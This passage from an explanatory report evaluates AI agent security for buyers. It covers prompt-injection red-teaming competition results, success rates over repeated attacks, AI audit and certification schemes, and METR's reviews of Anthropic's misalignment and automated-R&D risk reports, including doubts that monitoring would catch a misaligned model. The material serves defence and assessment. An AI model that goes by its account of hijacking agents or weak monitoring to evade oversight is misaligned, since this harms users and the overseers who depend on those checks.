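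Repeated attempts also raised the average success rate across five malicious tasks, from 57% on a single attempt to 80% over 25 attempts. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly succeed. The lower figure suggests that the attacks nearly always failed on some tasks, which is why CAISI recommends reporting results for each task. An average also gives sending a harmless email the same weight as stealing a user's files.

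The newest comparable results come from a competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with CAISI, its British counterpart and several AI developers. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack agents without the user noticing. They succeeded at least once against each of the 13 leading models tested.

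That finding is weaker than it may sound, because each model faced about 21,000 attempts on average, and one success in 21,000 is very different from 81%. The differences between models are more useful to a buyer. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that success rates varied sharply and didn't consistently follow how capable a model was, so the shop can't assume the most capable model is the safest. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models also tended to work on the less resistant ones, but not the reverse. Developers have released newer models since, so the shop would need fresh results for the one it rents.

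### What a passed test establishes

If testers make 300 independent attempts to trick the refund agent and all of them fail, they can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 1%. The upper limit after n failures and no successes is roughly 3 ÷ n. This limit holds only for attempts drawn from the same pool as the 300. It doesn't apply to an attack that nobody tried, which is what a real attacker will look for. The jump from 11% to 81% shows how much the success rate can differ between tested and untried attacks.

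Even a true rate of 1% offers little comfort if attackers can keep trying. The chance of at least one success in k independent attempts, each with probability p, is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 22% after 25 attempts and 63% after 100. A fraudster can send the shop 100 complaints in an afternoon.

Scores from different products are also hard to compare. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) notes that an attack success rate belongs to one test session, may not be reproducible, and depends on whether the attempts suit the product. For example, if a refund agent resists 500 requests for dangerous chemistry, the result doesn't show whether it can be manipulated into issuing improper refunds.

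These figures all measure how often someone can deceive a model, but the shop mainly wants to know how much money it could wrongly pay out. A deceived refund agent that can't get past the running-total check costs the shop at most $100 per customer in 30 days. OWASP's advice in the 2026 list, which Invicti quotes, is to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when the model is fooled. The shop can test this directly by assuming that an attacker has already deceived the agent. A tester replaces the refund agent with a program that requests the largest payments it can, and the builder adds up the money paid out.

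When checks are written in ordinary code, the shop can test more than a sample of cases. Doshi and colleagues used a program that explores every sequence of steps up to a set length, and with their rules in place it found none that leaked private data. Such a result covers even attacks that nobody has thought of, because it holds whatever the agent's reason for proposing an action. But it depends on an accurate model of the system. If the builder left out a second payment tool, or a label marks a customer's claim as a staff record, the proof doesn't cover the shop's actual system.

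## What audits and certificates establish

The shop can test its own refund system, but it can't easily test a builder's product before buying it. The builder is more likely to offer a certificate, badge or auditor's report. How useful these are depends on what the assessor examined, which differs widely among ISO/IEC 42001, the Cloud Security Alliance's STAR for AI and AIUC-1.

### Three schemes

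An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers an organisation's management system, within a scope the organisation declares. Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes a two-stage audit by an accredited certification body. The auditor first reviews the management system's documents and design, then how well it operates. An auditor would check that the shop has a procedure for overseeing refunds and follows it, but wouldn't normally try to trick the refund agent. Certification bodies have had their own AI standard, ISO/IEC 42006, since July 2025. According to ISO (2025), it adds requirements to the general rules for these bodies because auditors need specialised knowledge to assess AI.

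STAR for AI is built on the AICM, the Cloud Security Alliance's control catalogue. The Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* describes its levels. At Level 1, a company answers a questionnaire about its own controls, and it can earn an extra badge if software validates the answers. Level 2 requires an outside assessment, which can extend an ISO/IEC 27001 or ISO/IEC 42001 certificate or a SOC 2 report.

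The requirements for Level 2 have changed. Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2* describes the first version, from November 2025, which combined an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a completed questionnaire and an automated score. An outside auditor had checked the management system, but possibly no person outside the company had reviewed the answers about the AICM's controls. Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditors Guidance Document STAR for AI Certification* (March 2026) treats the certification as an extension to the scope of the ISO audit. A buyer should therefore check the date of a Level 2 listing.

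AIUC-1 is the only one of the three that always includes attacks on the agent itself. Schellman, the first audit firm authorised to assess companies against AIUC-1, describes the process in *What is AIUC-1* (2026). AIUC looks for gaps, helps the company fix them and runs technical tests. The auditor then examines the evidence and decides whether the company conforms.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | STAR for AI | AIUC-1 |
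|---|---|---|---|
| What the assessor examines | The management system | Answers about the AICM's controls; at Level 2, the controls too | Documents, technical controls and the agent's behaviour under attack |
| Who assesses | An accredited certification body | Level 1: the company, with optional automated scoring. Level 2: an outside auditor | AIUC tests the agent; an auditor that AIUC accredits reviews the rest |
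| How long it lasts | Three years, with annual audits | At Level 2, it depends on the underlying certificate or report | 12 months, with new tests at least every three months |
| What outsiders can see | The certificate, if the company publishes it | A listing in the public STAR Registry | The certificate; a buyer should ask for the report and the latest test results |

The periods for AIUC-1 come from *AIUC-1 Certification* by Fin, which holds the certificate. Some companies also list their ISO certificates in the STAR Registry. The Cloud Security Alliance names Anthropic, Sierra and Zendesk as early examples.

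It is harder to find out how much an auditor samples. ISO's public summary of ISO/IEC 42006 and the Alliance's page on STAR for AI give no minimum number of systems or records. For AIUC-1, the audit firm Sensiba describes a review of production code, configuration and logs, plus thousands of adversarial prompts, but the total doesn't show how many of those prompts were attempts to obtain a refund.

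### Design and operation

A control is well designed if it would achieve its purpose when people and software carry it out as written, but a well-designed control may not have operated throughout a period. Suppose the shop's running-total check works in January and December, but in July an engineer sets it to warn about refunds instead of holding them for a week, to clear a backlog. An auditor who reads the code will approve the design, and a tester who tries a $150 refund in December will see the software hold it, but neither will discover the change in July.

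SOC 2 Type II reports address this problem for general security controls. According to Fini, a vendor of customer service agents, they cover whether controls operated effectively over six to twelve months. But the auditor's sample can still miss the week when a control failed. If refunds above the limit are spread evenly over the year and the auditor picks 25 of them at random, the chance that none comes from that week is (51/52)²⁵, or about 62%.

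An AIUC-1 certificate can be based on a much shorter history. Schellman says the whole process, including repairs, typically takes four to eight weeks. If the builder adds the refund check in week three, the auditor will have at most a few weeks of records showing that it works. The quarterly tests add evidence over time, but each shows only how the system behaved when it was tested, and the week in July could fall between two of them.

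### A valid certificate for the wrong agent

Because the company usually proposes the scope, each scheme could miss the refund check:

| What the builder holds | What the audit covered | Why the shop is still exposed |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The builder's process for developing AI products | The process requires a refund threshold, but nobody has set one for this shop |
| STAR for AI Level 2 | The builder's cloud service | The shop controls the approval settings and has switched them off |
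| AIUC-1 certificate | A "support agent" made up of the orchestrator and the records agent | The builder added the refund agent two months later |

In the last case, even the quarterly tests wouldn't help if they covered only the original two agents. Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one and which to certify. He advises buyers to ask which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered. The quickest way for the shop to do this is to ask whether the assessor sent test requests to the payment tool in the configuration the shop will use.

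Some requirements also allow more than one kind of evidence. Zeltser warns that documentation alone can satisfy controls in AIUC-1's safety and society domains. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* summarises two of the society controls as "implement or document guardrails" against misuse. A buyer therefore can't infer from the certificate that these controls passed a technical test.

### Who earns money from a pass

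In all three schemes, companies generally choose and pay their own auditors, and an auditor known for failing clients may lose business. ISO certification has some protection against this because separate accreditation bodies supervise the certifiers. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* lists three such bodies that have accredited BSI for ISO/IEC 42001. BSI also audits operational controls for AIUC-1, but AIUC itself accredits BSI for that work.

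AIUC has the most roles. It writes the standard, helps companies meet it, tests their agents, issues the certificates and has a business interest in the insurance that follows. Fortune (2025) reported that it raised $15 million for this work from investors including an Anthropic co-founder. Zeltser compares the arrangement with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and some ratings were inflated.

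AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because AIUC would directly bear losses on certified agents. This argument would be strong if AIUC paid the claims, but *AIUC-1 Explained*, published by the security company Mindgard, describes AIUC as earning commission on a partner insurer's policies. If so, the partner bears the immediate loss, while AIUC earns more when more companies buy cover. AIUC would still suffer if insurers stopped trusting its certificates, but that incentive is weaker and takes longer to have an effect.

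The repair work creates a more ordinary conflict of interest. If AIUC advises a builder to add an approval check and then tests that check, it is partly assessing its own advice. The outside auditor, Schellman, reduces this problem and stresses that it only assesses and doesn't consult. However, it relies on AIUC for the adversarial tests, which make the scheme more informative than a review of documents. Publishing the tests and results for each certified agent would let buyers judge them without trusting either company.

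The Alliance is a non-profit, but it has interests too. It writes the AICM, runs the registry, provides the scoring tool and sells training.

### Software that collects and reads evidence

Auditors traditionally ask for screenshots and a selection of records. Automated evidence collection replaces some of this with software that connects to the company's systems and retrieves settings and logs on a schedule. For the refund system, a nightly program could do the following:

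1. Read the current limit and confirm that the check is set to hold payments, not just warn about them.
2. List every refund that took a customer past $100 in 30 days, and look for a matching approval from a manager's account.
3. Compare the payment provider's statement with the shop's log, and report any payment that has no logged decision.

The program would have found the week in July on its first night, because it looks at every refund instead of a sample of 25. The comparison with the provider's statement matters most, since it can reveal payments that bypassed the check and so were never logged. But the program covers only the accounts connected to it. If the builder adds a second payment provider and forgets to connect it, the nightly report won't show payments through that provider that bypassed the check.

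Document checking is easier to set up and shows less. Valid-AI-ted, an AI-powered tool from the Cloud Security Alliance, evaluates companies' self-assessments (*Valid-AI-ted Overview*, 2025). SecurityBrief UK reports that the tool is meant to make the quality of answers more consistent, because customers previously had to interpret them on their own. More consistent answers aren't necessarily true, though, and a builder with no approval check but a good writer might score higher than one that has a good check and describes it carelessly.

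### ComplianceAtlas

Driouich, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *ComplianceAtlas*, built a more specialised document checker for the EU AI Act. It reads a company's answers to a compliance questionnaire, identifies what kind of gap each answer reveals and recommends fixes. The team, from the travel technology company Amadeus, defined 20 types of gap in four areas. For the lender whose agents decide on loans, they might look like this:

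| Area | Types | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4 | The lender measures how often decisions are right but has set no minimum |
| Robustness | 6 | Nobody has tested the agents with instructions hidden in a payslip |
| Logging | 5 | The lender deletes logs after three months, though the Act's minimum is six |
| Human oversight | 5 | Staff can overturn a refusal, but nothing alerts them to doubtful ones |

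Each gap needs a different fix. A lender with no accuracy threshold has to choose one, while one that never checks accuracy after release has to build monitoring.

The software first applies fixed rules, searching for phrases that indicate a gap, such as "no production monitoring", and for phrases that rule one out. For log retention, it only compares numbers. If no rule applies and the answer is ambiguous, a language model chooses from the list of gap types. The model then reads all the answers together and removes any gap that another answer clearly contradicts. Finally, a second agent ranks possible fixes from a catalogue.

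Driouich and colleagues tested this on 41 questionnaire items from nine AI systems, in which two experts had marked 37 gaps. The software's precision was 0.800 and its recall 0.865, which corresponds to finding 32 of the 37 gaps and reporting eight that the experts hadn't marked. Its F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.831. GPT-4o, given a few examples, scored 0.533, which corresponds to about 24 gaps found and 29 false reports. GPT-4o is an old model, so the software's advantage over a current one may be smaller.

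About 87% of the top five fixes for each gap were relevant. But the top five included only 28% of the actions the experts had listed, so a lender shouldn't treat them as a complete plan.

The most common error Driouich and colleagues identify, at 23%, is confusing missing thresholds with missing monitoring. Another 18% concern whether the people overseeing a system have the information they need, because this takes such different forms in different industries. Unfamiliar wording accounts for 9%. In one case, a company wrote that it tracked a quality measure but computed it "offline only". The software flagged the lack of evaluation in real conditions but missed the lack of live monitoring. The paper doesn't explain the other half of the errors.

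Removing gaps contradicted elsewhere in a questionnaire reduced false positives from 69% to 12% in preliminary testing. At aggressive settings, however, recall fell from 1.000 to 0.710, so one confident sentence could hide a real gap.

The accuracy figures are promising for a small test but may overstate accuracy in general use. One vision system supplied 15 of the 41 items, five gap types had no test cases, and the team didn't formally measure how closely the two experts agreed. The team also checked its gap types against real questionnaires during development, and doesn't report excluding those questionnaires from the final test.

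Even a perfect score would apply only to what companies wrote. The shop's builder could answer "managers approve all refunds above the limit", and the software would find no gap, even if the running system pays $400 without approval to any customer who pleads hardship. A builder with a sound check might also forget to mention it and receive a list of unnecessary repairs. Driouich and colleagues acknowledge that evaluating adversarial testing, monitoring and the adequacy of an oversight screen requires a running or tested system. They call their software decision support and warn against treating its output as certification. It would be most useful before an audit, for deciding which answers to check against the real system first.

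### Agreeing with a conclusion but not with its evidence

A certificate usually gives a single verdict, which can hide how good the evidence was. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, separates the verdict from the quality of the evidence in its published reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. In those reports, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

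In its August 2026 report, Anthropic said the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models pursuing aims their developer didn't intend, was low as of July. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because safeguards or alignment training had worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

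Why a risk is low affects how long it will stay low. A shop might lose little money to fraud because its fraud check works, or because no fraudster has noticed the shop yet. An auditor who looked only at last year's losses would reach the same verdict in both cases, but in the second case that verdict could be wrong by next month. Anthropic's models are becoming more capable, so an argument that their risk is low because their capabilities are limited has a similar weakness.

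The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was fairly light. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers' conclusions didn't change while it reviewed their draft. The internal version included examples missing from the public one, and these led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside.

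METR reached similarly mixed verdicts on another risk, that AI might automate research and development. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

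METR had far more access for the November work, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could share its main conclusions and list the important evidence that it couldn't discuss. This is much better than undisclosed redaction, though outsiders still have to trust METR's judgement of the evidence they can't see.

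Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is premature to talk of "auditing" companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI, because the claims aren't standardised or cleanly verifiable and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk. That seems right for Anthropic's claims, but it doesn't apply to every claim about an AI system. For example, payment records can disprove the claim that "No customer receives more than $100 in 30 days without a manager's approval". Auditors should be able to check claims like this one much better, if the company makes them and the audit's scope includes the payment tool.

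### Fewer incidents?

Assessors in all three schemes check whether a company meets the requirements, and AIUC-1 also tests how an agent responds to attacks. None of the schemes measures whether certified companies have fewer or smaller incidents than uncertified ones, so a certificate by itself is not evidence that wrongful refunds will fall.

A simple comparison of certified and uncertified companies could be misleading, because well-run companies may be more likely to apply for certification. If 2% of companies had a serious incident each year and certification halved that rate, researchers would also need over 2,000 companies in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference within a year. They would need fewer companies if they counted smaller losses, such as wrongful refunds.

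Insurers will have claims records, but these may lack a comparison group. InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that a voice AI company obtained cover through the certificate. If an insurer covers only certified agents, it can't learn how often uncertified ones fail from its own claims. It could still compare claims with the results of the quarterly tests. If agents that did badly in the tests later cost the insurer no more than the others, buyers would have good reason to doubt that the tests measure the right things.
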